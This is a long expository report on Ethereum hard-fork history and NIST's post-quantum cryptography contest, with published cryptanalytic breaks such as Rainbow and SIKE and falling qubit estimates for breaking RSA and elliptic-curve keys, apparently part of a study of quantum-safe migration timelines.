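2. Client teams try the features on temporary test networks. Beiko, Stokes and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7723*, suggest that a proposal should run there for at least a week without critical bugs before developers schedule it.
3. The teams release their software. For 30 days the Foundation pays outsiders to find bugs in it.
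4. The public test networks upgrade, with at least 14 days for each.
5. Once those are stable, developers choose a date for the real network at least 30 days ahead, because application builders asked for the time.

That comes to at least 74 days after the software is ready. Rokish adds that the process changes constantly and that this version is less than a year old.

While Ethereum still had miners, developers usually scheduled hard forks by block number, and the date could slip by a day or two because blocks arrived irregularly. Validators now propose blocks in twelve-second slots, so developers can schedule a fork for an exact time. The Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka Mainnet Announcement* (2025) set the last fork of 2025 for 21:49:11 UTC on 3 December.

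### The DAO fork and the lasting split

Much less of this procedure existed in 2016. That June, an attacker drained more than 3.6 million ether from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract. The contract paid out before it recorded the withdrawal, so the attacker collected the money with another contract, whose code ran on receipt and requested the same payment again. Programmers call this *re-entrancy*. The fund's rules kept the attacker from moving the ether out until 14 July, so developers had about a month to respond.

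They first tried a soft fork, in which miners would refuse transactions that took ether out of the fund. On 28 June, Lange (2016) warned in *Security Alert* that the new code let anyone make miners run programs, up to a block's computation limit, without paying. The workaround was to go back to the previous version or switch off the soft fork.

The hard fork that replaced it activated five days after Wilcke (2016) published its specification in *To fork or not to fork* on 15 July. At block 1,920,000, nodes would move all the ether held by a list of accounts into a recovery contract, from which investors could withdraw one ether for every 100 of their DAO tokens. An online vote by ether holders would decide whether Geth, the most widely used client, joined the fork by default. More than 85 percent of the votes favoured the fork. According to *Introduction to Ethereum governance*, turnout was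 very low, most people did not know about the vote, and only ether holders could take part.

On 20 July the fork moved about 12 million ether, including coins that friendly hackers had taken from the fund to protect them. Buterin (2016) estimated in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85 percent of miners were on the new chain. The fork shifted the balances in one block and left the earlier blocks unchanged, although Fortune (2016) called it a full rollback of the malicious transactions.

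Some miners refused, arguing that only one contract had failed, not the protocol. They kept the old chain going as Ethereum Classic, and everyone who had held ether now held it on both chains. A signed payment on one chain was also valid on the other, so a person who received ten ether could copy the payment and collect ten Ethereum Classic coins as well. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) committed the Foundation's resources to the new chain and advised owners to separate their two balances through a special contract. Ethereum did not add built-in protection against copied payments until November.

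The fork is a precedent for moving coins without their holders' signatures, which an emergency rescue after a quantum theft would also require. But developers in 2016 knew which accounts held the stolen ether, and the thief could not spend it for weeks, whereas a thief with forged signatures could spend the coins at once. The Ethereum community has since adopted a policy of not intervening to fix contract bugs or recover lost funds.

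### Two forks during an attack

In September and October 2016, attackers flooded Ethereum with operations that used little gas but made nodes do a lot of work. Ethereum Classic, which ran nearly the same code, was also affected. *Gas Reprice Hard Fork on ETC block 2,500,000 (October 25)* (Arvicco, 2016) describes both networks as hardly usable.

Patches to the clients helped, but gas prices were part of the protocol, so raising them required a hard fork. On 13 October, in *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes*, Swende (2016) announced one fork to raise the prices and a second to remove the empty accounts the attackers had created. The Foundation meanwhile advised miners to lower the limit on computation per block. Developers postponed the first fork by 6,000 blocks to allow more testing, but it still activated on 18 October, five days after the announcement.

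The second fork followed on 22 November. According to *Hard Fork No. 4* (Jameson, 2016), it contained the clean-up, another price rise, a cap on contract size, and the protection against copied payments that users had lacked since July.

Two days later the chain split because clients processed one kind of transaction differently. When a transaction deleted empty accounts and then ran out of gas, a node should have undone the deletions, but Geth did not. Parity, a rival client, had a narrower version of the same fault. Miners produced about 165 blocks on Geth's side, roughly 40 minutes' work, before they abandoned it and lost the rewards. In a security alert about the split, Buterin (2016) advised exchanges to run several clients and halt automatically if one fell more than about ten blocks out of step.

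### Constantinople, stopped with 32 hours left

Jameson (2019), in *Ethereum Constantinople Upgrade Announcement*, set the next contested date, scheduling the Constantinople upgrade for block 7,080,000, which developers expected on 16 January 2019. One change lowered the fee for updating a contract's stored data. On 15 January the security firm ChainSecurity reported that this would make re-entrancy attacks possible again.

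A contract that receives ether gets 2,300 gas to run its own code. Changing a stored value had always cost at least 5,000 gas, so this code could not do it. Under Constantinople, a second change to the same value within one transaction would cost 200. ChainSecurity's *Constantinople enables new Reentrancy Attack* (2019) illustrates the danger with a contract that divides a deposit between two accounts. An attacker controls both accounts and sets the first one's share to 100 percent. The contract pays the first account the whole deposit, and on receipt that account's code changes the share to zero. The contract then calculates the second payment from the new share and pays out the whole deposit again, using other customers' money.

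MyCrypto's *Ethereum Constantinople Postponed Out of an Abundance of Caution* (2019), written jointly by people involved, gives a timeline. ChainSecurity reported the flaw at 3:09 a.m. Pacific time. Developers, wallet companies and security firms joined a call at 10:15 and decided by 12:08 to postpone the fork. Two firms had scanned the blockchain without finding a vulnerable contract, but they could not finish before the scheduled fork.

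Every operator who had upgraded on time now had 32 hours to install another version, go back to an older one or change a setting. The Ethereum Cat Herders, a volunteer group, could reach about three quarters of the miners, as well as the exchanges, through a Skype group and an email list. Three days later, according to The Next Web's *Ethereum devs reschedule Constantinople hard fork for late Feb* (2019), developers agreed on a call to move the fork to late February. It went ahead then, without the change that would have made storage cheaper.

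None of the clients had a bug. Reviewers had a long time to examine the proposal, but they checked the new rule and not its effect on contracts already running. Operators could not have checked for that effect themselves, so they depended on ChainSecurity noticing it in time.

### The difficulty bomb and the Merge

Ethereum's developers planned from early on to replace miners with validators, a method called *proof of stake*. In 2015 they added a deadline to the protocol. The *difficulty bomb* would make the miners' puzzle harder and harder, until blocks came so slowly that the old chain was useless. Doing nothing would then stop being an option, even for miners who disliked the change. But the developers were not ready in time, and six forks put the bomb off:

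| Fork | Activated | Postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantium | October 2017 | One year |
| Constantinople | February 2019 | About a year |
| Muir Glacier | January 2020 | 4 million blocks, about 611 days |
| London | August 2021 | To December 2021 |
| Arrow Glacier | December 2021 | To June 2022 |
| Gray Glacier | June 2022 | To September 2022 |

The Muir Glacier, Arrow Glacier and Gray Glacier forks only postponed the difficulty bomb. Muir Glacier came weeks after the Istanbul fork of December 2019, so operators had to upgrade twice in quick succession. If each postponement was a guess at when proof of stake would be ready, the one in Byzantium was off by almost four years and the one in Gray Glacier was right. The bomb forced people to upgrade regularly, but it could not hold developers to a date because they could always postpone it with another fork.

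The switch, called the Merge, took place in stages. Developers launched a separate proof-of-stake network, the Beacon Chain, on 1 December 2020, after it had attracted the 16,384 deposits of 32 ether that it needed to be secure. It ran beside the main network for 21 months without handling ordinary payments. Its developers skipped the formal EIP process to agree on changes faster. They rehearsed a hard fork on it in October 2021 and prepared it for the Merge with another on 6 September 2022.

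For the final step, developers set a total amount of mining work as the trigger instead of a block number. Miners reached that total on 15 September 2022, and mining stopped at the next block. Validators still could not withdraw their deposits, because developers had left that feature for a later fork, which activated in April 2023.

### Forks since the Merge

Developers then activated one fork a year until 2025, when they activated two. Dencun, which made data cheaper for the networks built on top of Ethereum, activated in March 2024, and Pectra followed 14 months later. Beiko, who chaired the calls, explains that developers had accepted more proposals for Pectra than they could build and test at once, and had to split it in two.

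Pectra then had configuration problems on two public test networks (Nixo, *Checkpoint*, 2025). After it ran successfully on a third, developers tentatively chose 30 April for activation (Galaxy, *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #208 Writeup*, 2025), but the fork activated on 7 May. For Fusaka, the Ethereum Foundation (2025) said it would name a date only after all three public test networks had upgraded. Fusaka activated on 3 December, seven months after Pectra, and the next two forks have targets of 2026 and 2027.

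### Threats kept secret until a fork

A regular upgrade schedule also lets developers include security fixes without drawing attention to them. On 4 October 2019, security researchers Hubert Ritzdorf and Matthias Egli, working with Daniel Perez, reported a way to slow the whole network. Every node keeps a database of all accounts, and looking up a random one takes several slow disk reads. A block full of such lookups took a Parity node about 90 seconds to process and a Geth node about 70, while the network produced a block about every 15 seconds. Filling a block would have cost the attacker a few ether.

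*Dodging a bullet* (Swende and Szilagyi, 2021) describes the response. Developers of three clients learned of the report the same day on a private channel. Others heard at a conference in Osaka that month, and Ethereum Classic's developers also had the report. The repair took 18 months. Swende first proposed an extra charge for lookups that found nothing, but Szilagyi found a way round it. Meanwhile, Geth's team reorganised its database so that one read was enough, and added the change in March 2020, which gave some protection before any fork. The Berlin fork of 15 April 2021 then raised the gas charge for an account's first lookup in each transaction. Together the two changes cut the time to process a worst-case block from 14.3 seconds to 0.3. The public explanation came on 18 May 2021, more than 19 months after the report.

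Swende and Szilagyi call the attack an "open secret". Perez had helped write a paper on the same weakness in gas prices, published in September 2019, somebody disclosed the attack by mistake at least once, and developers alluded to it on their public calls. The secret probably held because an attacker would have paid to slow the network and stolen nothing, and because developers could give other reasons for the repairs, such as faster synchronisation and better gas prices. Some fees rose, and nobody told users the main reason.

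The other case lasted six weeks. Since the Merge, each node has run two clients, one that processes transactions and one that follows the validators' votes, and the two exchange blocks as messages. Geth rejected some large messages that some other clients accepted. An attacker could therefore have repeatedly filled blocks with large transactions that a minority of nodes would accept and the majority, which ran Geth, would reject. According to *Sepolia Incident* (Van der Wijden, Wahrstätter and Jayanthi, 2024), the weakness had existed since the Merge.

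Foundation staff and a developer of the client Besu found the bug on 6 February 2024, while testing an unusually large transaction on a public test network. They first decided that every client should lower its limit to five megabytes. Overnight they realised that many smaller transactions together could still exceed it, and by morning they had decided to raise the limits instead. Geth released the fix on 9 February. Dencun activated on 13 March, and an account of the bug was published eight days later.

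The fork made this kind of secrecy workable. Nodes without recent software could not follow the chain after Dencun, so operators had to upgrade, and the repair could spread without anyone explaining why it mattered. Geth's *Vulnerability disclosure* explains that operators take weeks or months to update even for a scheduled fork, so announcing a flaw would help attackers first. Since November 2020 the Geth team has waited four to eight weeks to reveal that a release contained a security fix, and another four to eight weeks to give details. The Ethereum Foundation (2022) tells only the teams whose clients have the flaw, disguises the repair, and aims to publish the flaw within 90 days.

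Keeping quiet about a software error can also hurt the users the secrecy is meant to protect. In November 2020, nodes running an old version of Geth split from the rest of the network at block 11,234,873 because of an error that newer versions did not contain. The split caused outages. According to ForkLog, James Prestwich, founder of the software company Summa, objected that Geth's team should have warned users.

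### Ethereum's method against Bitcoin's

Bitcoin has activated two soft forks since the DAO fork. Ethereum upgrades faster partly because it doesn't wait for miners to signal support. Bitcoin's miners delayed SegWit for eight months by not signalling, but Ethereum's miners had no such way to delay the Merge, which ended their business. The drawback is that Ethereum's node operators must keep upgrading their software, whereas Bitcoin's can stop.

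None of the 18 forks required ordinary account owners to do anything, except that DAO investors had to claim their refunds. The forks are a good guide to how quickly Ethereum could start accepting a quantum-safe signature, but they provide little evidence of how quickly owners would switch to one.

The speed also depends on a small group of developers whose releases others follow. In 2017 the Foundation employed Geth's developers, and Geth ran on about 69 percent of nodes. It still had a majority in 2024. CoinDesk's *Ethereum Client Update Sets Byzantium Hard Fork Date* judged that putting a block number into Geth made the fork much more likely to happen at that block. Geth's developers have no formal power to compel anyone, and *Introduction to Ethereum governance* argues that this makes them avoid contentious changes. But an operator who refuses a fork has to find enough others to keep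 a separate chain running.

Rokish, who works for the Ethereum Foundation, denies that the Foundation or Buterin decides what goes into upgrades, and cites a list of Buterin's proposals that failed. In 2024 two people outside the client teams, Eric Connor and Mariano Conti, began persuading validators to raise the limit on computation per block. The developers had to drop some of their other priorities to test whether this was safe. The limit rose from 30 million to 45 million gas between February and October 2025, according to the Ethereum Foundation (2025). Another of Rokish's examples suggests that Buterin does have influence. Developers had planned to include in Fusaka a large overhaul of how contracts run, but it was removed partly because of a post by Buterin suggesting that Ethereum might replace the underlying system altogether.

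## NIST's search for replacement cryptography, 2015 to 2025

In August 2015 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the rules for protecting the government's classified systems, told its suppliers that it would soon start moving to quantum-resistant cryptography. No quantum computer could break a key in use, and few people expected one soon. One guess, in a commentary that month on the security and law website Lawfare, was that a practical machine was 30 to 40 years away.

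The reasons NSA (2021) gives are how long its customers' systems and data must last and what it costs to convert them, which correspond to x and y in Mosca's inequality. The agency had also just spent a decade pushing suppliers towards elliptic curves, and NSA's *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite* acknowledges that the move took a great deal of effort. The NSA advised anyone who had not yet made the move to avoid spending much on it and to prepare for quantum-resistant methods instead. A deadline also influenced the timing of the announcement. According to NSA's *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite and Quantum Computing FAQ*, commercial products bought for classified systems would have had to include elliptic curves from October 2015. Without the announcement, some buyers would have paid for two migrations in a row.

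### A contest judged by attackers

NIST had begun its own project in 2012. In December 2016, NIST's *Announcing Request for Nominations for Public-Key Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms* (2016) invited anyone to propose new signature and encryption methods by 30 November 2017. NIST modelled the process on the public contests that produced AES, the standard method for encrypting data with a shared key, and the hash function SHA-3. According to NIST slides, the schedule allowed three to five years for analysis and two more to produce draft standards, which put the drafts between late 2022 and late 2024. They came out in August 2023.

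Teams submitted 82 candidates, and NIST accepted 69 as complete. It kept 26 in January 2019 and narrowed these to 15 in July 2020, with seven finalists and eight alternates. In July 2022 it chose four methods to standardise and sent four others to a further round. These counts come from Alagic, Apon and colleagues (2022), *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*.

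Nobody can prove outright that a public-key method is secure. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that breaking it is as hard as solving some well-known problem, but not that the problem itself is hard. The evidence that it is hard is that capable people have tried to solve it and failed, so NIST encouraged as many as possible to try. It published every design and ran a public mailing list where anyone could announce an attack. Between rounds, teams could make small repairs but not redesign their methods.

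Most attacks led only to repairs. The designers of HQC, an encryption method, dropped one version after researchers broke it in the second round. Researchers also found that the software for FrodoKEM, another encryption method, leaked information through its running time, and its team fixed the code. NIST dropped GeMSS, a signature method, after an attack in the third round. Its designers had modified an older, very slow scheme in two ways to make it secure at a practical speed, but the attack showed that these changes added almost no security. Repairing GeMSS would have made it unacceptably slow.

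### Rainbow falls in a weekend

Rainbow, a signature method that Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed in 2005, was one of three signature finalists. In the smallest version from the second round, the public key is a set of 64 quadratic equations in 96 unknowns, and a signature is a solution to them. Solving such a system from scratch is very hard, but the key's owner knows a hidden structure in the equations and can use it to solve them one layer at a time.

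In early 2022 Ward Beullens of IBM Research in Zurich found a shortcut. According to Beullens, in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, the attack has four steps:

1. The hidden structure includes a family of secret vectors, lists of 96 numbers that make every equation equal zero. The attacker picks a vector at random and uses it to derive 64 linear equations. For about one pick in 15, one of the secret vectors also satisfies these.
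2. The linear equations eliminate 64 of the 96 unknowns, and a further trick removes one more. That leaves 63 quadratic equations in 31 unknowns.
3. A laptop solves this smaller system, or finds that the pick was a bad one, in three hours and 32 minutes. Fifteen picks take about 53 hours.
4. One secret vector is enough to strip off Rainbow's outer layer. What remains is an older scheme, called Oil and Vinegar, with numbers too small to be secure.

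The best earlier attack needed about 2^123 basic operations, and this one needed 2^61. Rainbow's designers had already enlarged its parameters slightly for the third round, which made the attack about 256 times more work, or roughly a year and a half on the same laptop. That was still far too little for a signature meant to resist governments. The attack remained impractical against the larger versions.

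Rainbow was 17 years old when this happened, but it had gone years without new kinds of attack mainly because few people were looking for them. Beullens noted in an earlier paper that none had been published since 2008. The contest drew researchers back. During the second round they found a much faster way to solve one of the underlying problems, and during the third Beullens cut the security of the smallest version by a factor of about a million. Rainbow's team argued that the scheme still met NIST's requirements.

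### SIKE falls in an hour

SIKE was an encryption method with unusually small keys of a few hundred bytes. It used elliptic curves, but not in the way that Shor's algorithm breaks. The secret was a map, called an *isogeny*, between two public curves. Finding the map from the two curves alone appeared to be hard even for a quantum computer.

To arrive at the same key, two people each also had to publish where their secret map sent certain points on the starting curve. The MIT mathematician Sutherland wrote in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (2022) that these extra points had always been a concern. On 5 July 2022 NIST sent SIKE to the fourth round. Alagic and colleagues wrote in the third-round report that SIKE "seems promising but needs further study".

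On 30 July, 25 days into the further study, a member of NIST's mailing list posting as Doge Protocol (2022), in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, drew attention to a new paper by Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium. They had recovered the secret key of SIKE's smallest version in about 62 minutes on a single processor core. The largest version took 20 hours and 37 minutes. Their program also took a few minutes to break a reduced version for which Microsoft had offered a $50,000 prize.

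The attack uses a theorem that Ernst Kani proved in 1997. With the published points, an attacker can use the theorem to test whether a guess at the first part of the secret is right, and so find the secret piece by piece. The secret in SIKE's smallest version has 137 base-3 digits, or about 10^65 possibilities. By Sutherland's formula, guessing a digit or two at a time takes only about 300 tests.

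David Jao, one of SIKE's designers, confirmed on the mailing list within 15 minutes that the result was legitimate. He said a randomly generated starting curve might block the attack, but that this needed more analysis. Eleven days later, another paper claimed to break that version too. Castryck and Decru (2023) point out in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* that the method behind SIKE dated from 2011. By the time they published the finished paper, they had cut the attack on the smallest version of SIKE to ten minutes. SIKE's designers advised people to stop using it.

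NIST had standardised neither method, so the contest worked as intended. But two researchers broke SIKE by applying a theorem that was already 25 years old, and they could just as easily have done so after NIST had approved it.

The attacks on GeMSS, Rainbow and SIKE each exploited something the designers had added to make the method practical. Rainbow's layers made signatures smaller than those of plain Oil and Vinegar, which remains unbroken at proper sizes. SIKE's extra points let two people agree on a key, and isogeny methods that do not publish such points escaped the attack. In May 2026, Oil and Vinegar and an isogeny signature called SQIsign were among the nine candidates in the third round of a separate contest for further signature methods, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*. HSToday's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum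 Cryptography Algorithms for Third Review* gives the round's expected length as about two years.

### The cost of moving too early, and hybrids

In July 2020, 15 candidates remained, all of which had survived two rounds of public attack. Three of them were broken within about two years. A company that had picked one of the 15 at random to get ahead of Q-day would therefore have had a one-in-five chance of needing a second migration. Until it finished that migration, it would have been worse off than if it had done nothing, because breaking Rainbow or SIKE took ordinary hardware, while breaking elliptic curves would have taken a quantum computer that nobody had.

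A few people did adopt Rainbow early. SandboxAQ's *Recent Updates in PQC and Why We Should Learn to Love Cryptanalysis* reports that it was already in use in a version of the private-network program WireGuard and in a cryptocurrency. GitLab's *oqs's Post-Quantum Signature scheme Rainbow level I parametersets broken* records that the affected versions were removed from a widely used library of post-quantum software.

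A *hybrid* removes most of this risk. When a browser opens a hybrid connection, it sends the server two public keys, one for elliptic curves and one for a post-quantum method. The server replies to both, so the two computers share two secrets. They feed both into a hash function, which produces the single key that encrypts the session. An attacker who recovers only one secret cannot compute that key. For a hybrid signature, the signer signs with both an old method and a new one, and the recipient accepts the message only if both signatures are valid.

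In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested a hybrid of SIKE and elliptic-curve cryptography on real connections from Chrome. Anyone who had recorded that traffic could have broken the SIKE half with an ordinary computer in 2022, but they could not have read the traffic because the elliptic-curve half was still secure.

In 2015, the NSA recommended that customers who needed long-term secrecy add a second layer of protection using large keys shared in advance, since quantum computers do little to weaken shared-key encryption. This works for a closed group that can distribute keys beforehand, but not for a shopper visiting a website for the first time.

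A hybrid protects traffic only while at least one of its two methods remains unbroken. If the new method turns out to be weak, an attacker who recorded the traffic can read it after Q-day, when the elliptic-curve method is broken too. A hybrid therefore gives early adopters time to replace a weak method, but it doesn't keep what they have already sent secret after Q-day.

Hybrid signatures lag behind hybrid encryption. Regenscheid (2026), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography Update on NIST Standard/Guidelines*, lists hybrid signatures for web traffic as still in draft and reports that work on post-quantum signatures for the records that translate website names into addresses has stalled.

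### What NIST chose

NIST published three Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) on 13 August 2024, almost eight years after its call for proposals.

**FIPS 203** defines ML-KEM, formerly Kyber, which two computers use to agree on a key. It relies on a problem called *learning with errors*. The equations 2a + 3b = 19 and 5a + b = 15 have the solution a = 2 and b = 5. If somebody secretly changes the right-hand sides to 20 and 14, ordinary algebra gives about a = 1.7 and b = 5.5. The true values are still easy to guess with two unknowns, but with hundreds of unknowns and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, no known method finds them in a reasonable time. The problem is equivalent to finding a nearby point in a *lattice*, a regular grid, with hundreds of dimensions.

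**FIPS 204** defines ML-DSA, formerly Dilithium, a signature method that also relies on lattice problems. NIST recommends it for general use.

FIPS 205 defines SLH-DSA, formerly SPHINCS+, a signature method that relies only on hash functions. To forge a signature, an attacker would have to defeat the one-way property of a function such as SHA-256. Cryptographers trust the assumption that this is infeasible more than any other on the list, but the signatures are long and slow to produce. NIST chose SLH-DSA as a fallback in case somebody breaks lattice-based cryptography.

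Falcon, the fourth algorithm NIST chose in 2022, is a lattice signature scheme that produces much smaller signatures. It is hard to program safely because it needs floating-point arithmetic, whose timing can reveal the secret key. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017), a web page last updated in August 2026, lists no published standard for it.

That left key exchange without a fallback. NIST wanted one that did not depend on lattices, so that a single mathematical discovery could not leave it without a standard. After SIKE fell, the three remaining candidates all used error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair noise. On 11 March 2025 NIST (2025) announced that it had chosen HQC. In November 2026 a new result on lattices renewed the concern about relying on them alone.

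In HQC the sender encodes a message and adds so much noise that only the recipient can recover it. The recipient's secret key removes most of the noise, and the code corrects the rest. Occasionally too much noise remains and decryption fails. An attacker who causes enough failures can work out the key, so they must be extremely rare. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2025), in *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*, explain that the failure rate decided the choice between HQC and its closest rival, BIKE. BIKE's keys and messages were smaller, but its designers' estimates of the failure rate had been wrong before, and researchers had attacked it on that point as late as the fourth round.

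The other rival, Classic McEliece, is based on a method published in 1978 that has withstood attack since. Its public keys are at least 261,120 bytes long, and NIST doubted that many people would use it. The agency expected to finish the HQC standard around 2027.

The table compares the smallest version of each method with today's elliptic curves. All sizes are in bytes.

| Method | Use | Rests on | Public key | Reply or signature |
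|---|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 (today) | Key exchange | Elliptic curves | 32 | 32 |
| ML-KEM-512 | Key exchange | Lattices | 800 | 768 |
| HQC-128 | Key exchange | Error-correcting codes | 2,249 | 4,497 |
| ECDSA P-256 (today) | Signature | Elliptic curves | 64 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Signature | Lattices | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| Falcon-512 | Signature | Lattices | 897 | 666 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Signature | Hash functions | 32 | 7,856 |

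Browsers generally use the next size up, ML-KEM-768, whose key and reply total 2,272 bytes, the 2.3 kilobytes that Gupta and Rana counted. Signatures are harder to accommodate. An ML-DSA key and signature together are 29 times the size of their elliptic-curve equivalents. Regenscheid says the extra data may be a serious problem for satellite navigation and messages between vehicles, because their radio links carry so little.

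### How long earlier replacements took

Cryptographers have replaced weak standards before, and both of the best-known cases took far longer than writing the new standard did.

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Its keys had 56 bits, and in the same year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a machine costing $20 million could try all of them in a day. The cost of such a machine would predictably fall, but NIST did not ask for a successor until 1997. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine it had built for under $250,000. NIST published the successor, AES, in 2001 and withdrew DES in 2005, 28 years after Diffie and Hellman's estimate.

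Many banks did not move to AES even then. They used Triple DES, which runs DES three times with different keys and so works with much of the existing equipment. Card networks had to set deadlines for cash machines to support it. NIST allowed Triple DES for encrypting new data until the end of 2023, 22 years after AES became available.

By 2002, NIST had published SHA-2, the successor to the hash function SHA-1. In February 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu showed how to find two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash about 2,000 times faster than by trial and error. Such a pair would let a forger get a signature on a harmless document and attach it to a harmful one. NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures by the end of 2010, then allowed some of them to continue until the end of 2013.

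Browser makers forced websites to change by announcing that they would stop accepting certificates signed with SHA-1. Chrome began showing warnings well before the cut-off, and a site that ignored the change would have lost its visitors. Chrome stopped accepting the certificates in January 2017, 12 years after the warning about SHA-1 and a few weeks before researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first two different inputs with the same SHA-1 hash. Equipment without a browser took longer to change. In 2016 Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, let a certificate company issue new SHA-1 certificates for the payment processor Worldpay because thousands of its card terminals could not use anything newer. NIST's date for retiring SHA-1 everywhere is the end of 2030.

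The plan for quantum-safe methods is faster than these earlier migrations. NIST has proposed to disallow elliptic curves and RSA after 2035, 11 years after it published the replacements. Triple DES lasted 22 years after the publication of AES, and SHA-1 will have had 28 years after that of SHA-2. Owners also benefited from switching to AES because it was faster than Triple DES, whereas the new signatures mostly take up more space. Browser makers can put the same pressure on websites again, but they have no such influence over factory controllers or Bitcoin wallets.

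## The expected date moves closer and governments set deadlines, 2022 to September 2026

NIST's plan to retire RSA and elliptic curves after 2035 followed a target that the US government had set in 2022. Since then, researchers have repeatedly cut their estimates of how large a quantum computer an attacker would need. In June 2026 the government set earlier deadlines for its most important systems.

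### How large a machine an attacker needs

Most estimates concern two targets, RSA-2048 and an elliptic curve with 256-bit keys. RSA-2048 is an older method still in wide use, and it is secure as long as nobody can factor a number of 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits. Bitcoin and Ethereum use 256-bit elliptic curve keys.

A *physical qubit* is the hardware that stores one unit of quantum information. Good ones make an error about once in a thousand operations, but Shor's algorithm needs billions of operations without a mistake. Engineers therefore plan to combine many physical qubits into one *logical qubit* so that the machine can detect and correct errors.

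In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could break an RSA-2048 key in eight hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the number of qubits to under a million, with a running time of less than a week. Both estimates assume a square grid on which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, one error per thousand operations, and a microsecond for each round of error correction.

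Much of the reduction in qubits came from a change in the arithmetic. Earlier versions of the attack held whole 2,048-bit numbers in quantum memory. The new one, which builds on a 2024 method by three other researchers, works with remainders after division by small primes. To multiply 23 by 41 this way, one can work out the product's remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13, which are 5, 8 and 7. The only number below 1,001 with those remainders is 943. Because the quantum computer handles one prime at a time, it can reuse the same few qubits. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) reports a reduction from about 6,190 logical qubits to 1,399.

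Gidney's design also stores idle logical qubits more densely, using 430 physical qubits for each instead of 1,352. The whole machine needs 897,864 physical qubits, which Gidney rounds up to a million. Each run takes 12 hours and an attacker would need about ten runs, so the attack would take about five days.

Breaking elliptic-curve keys takes a smaller machine because the keys are shorter. In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that fewer than half a million physical qubits could recover a 256-bit key, on hardware like that in Gidney's paper. Their faster version needs 70 million of the slow operations that dominate the running time, which would take about 18 minutes at 15 microseconds each. Half of the work is the same for every key, so an attacker could do it in advance and finish about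 nine minutes after seeing a public key. A Bitcoin payment waits ten minutes on average for a block, and Babbush and colleagues estimate that the attacker would have a little under a 41 percent chance of stealing the coins before the payment is confirmed. Hiding a public key until its owner spends the coins would then no longer be enough to protect them.

Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, withheld the design of the attack to avoid helping attackers. They instead published a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets anyone check that they have a working design of the stated size without seeing it. The secrecy achieved little. According to Żarski and colleagues, an independent team openly published a design requiring comparable resources in June. By late July, entrants in a public contest, some of them using AI, had more than halved the resources needed for the main step by the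 contest's scoring, although resources are counted differently for the two designs.

Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten on the same hardware, and the papers with lower estimates assumed different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take fewer than 100,000 physical qubits. Babbush and colleagues object that each qubit would need links to ten others, that nobody has simulated the error correction extensively, and that the attack would take nearly a month.

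*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a machine that uses single atoms as qubits and moves them with laser beams. With 26,000 atoms, it could break an elliptic-curve key in ten days. The 10,000-qubit version in the title would take roughly a hundred times as long, nearly three years. Even the ten-day machine is too slow to intercept a payment. An attacker could use it to steal exposed coins, but it would decrypt only about 36 recorded connections a year if each had its own temporary key.

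In October 2026 *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated that, with about 30,000 qubits, a cat-qubit machine would break an elliptic-curve key in an hour, instead of ten days for atoms. Cat qubits, which the French company Alice & Bob is developing, suppress one of the two kinds of quantum error, so the machine has less to correct. The estimates assume that the suppressed kind occurs in a qubit about once a century, far less often than in any measurement so far. If it occurred once an hour, breaking RSA-2048 would take about 45,000 qubits instead of 22,593.

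| Published | Estimate by | Target | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Square grid |
| May 2025 | Gidney | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Square grid |
| February 2026 | Webster and colleagues | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Ten links per qubit |
| March 2026 | Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | Square grid |
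| March 2026 | Cain and colleagues | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | 10 days | Atoms |
| March 2026 | Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | Atoms |
| October 2026 | Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3 days | Cat qubits |
| October 2026 | Pappalardo and colleagues | 256-bit curve | 29,588 | 1 hour | Cat qubits |

Only the three square-grid rows are estimates for the same assumed machine. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* presents tens of millions, a million, 100,000 and 10,000 qubits as one falling series, but the last figure is for the three-year attack on an elliptic curve. The fall from 20 million to one million is the best evidence that the attack itself now requires fewer resources.

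All of these estimates are single numbers with wide margins. *Surface codes*, the usual form of error correction, stop working above a certain error rate, and close to that limit a small rise in errors requires many more qubits. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) repeats the RSA-2048 calculation with error rates measured on real superconducting machines. The middle estimate is 4.6 times higher than the conventional figure, and the top of the 90 percent range is about forty times the bottom.

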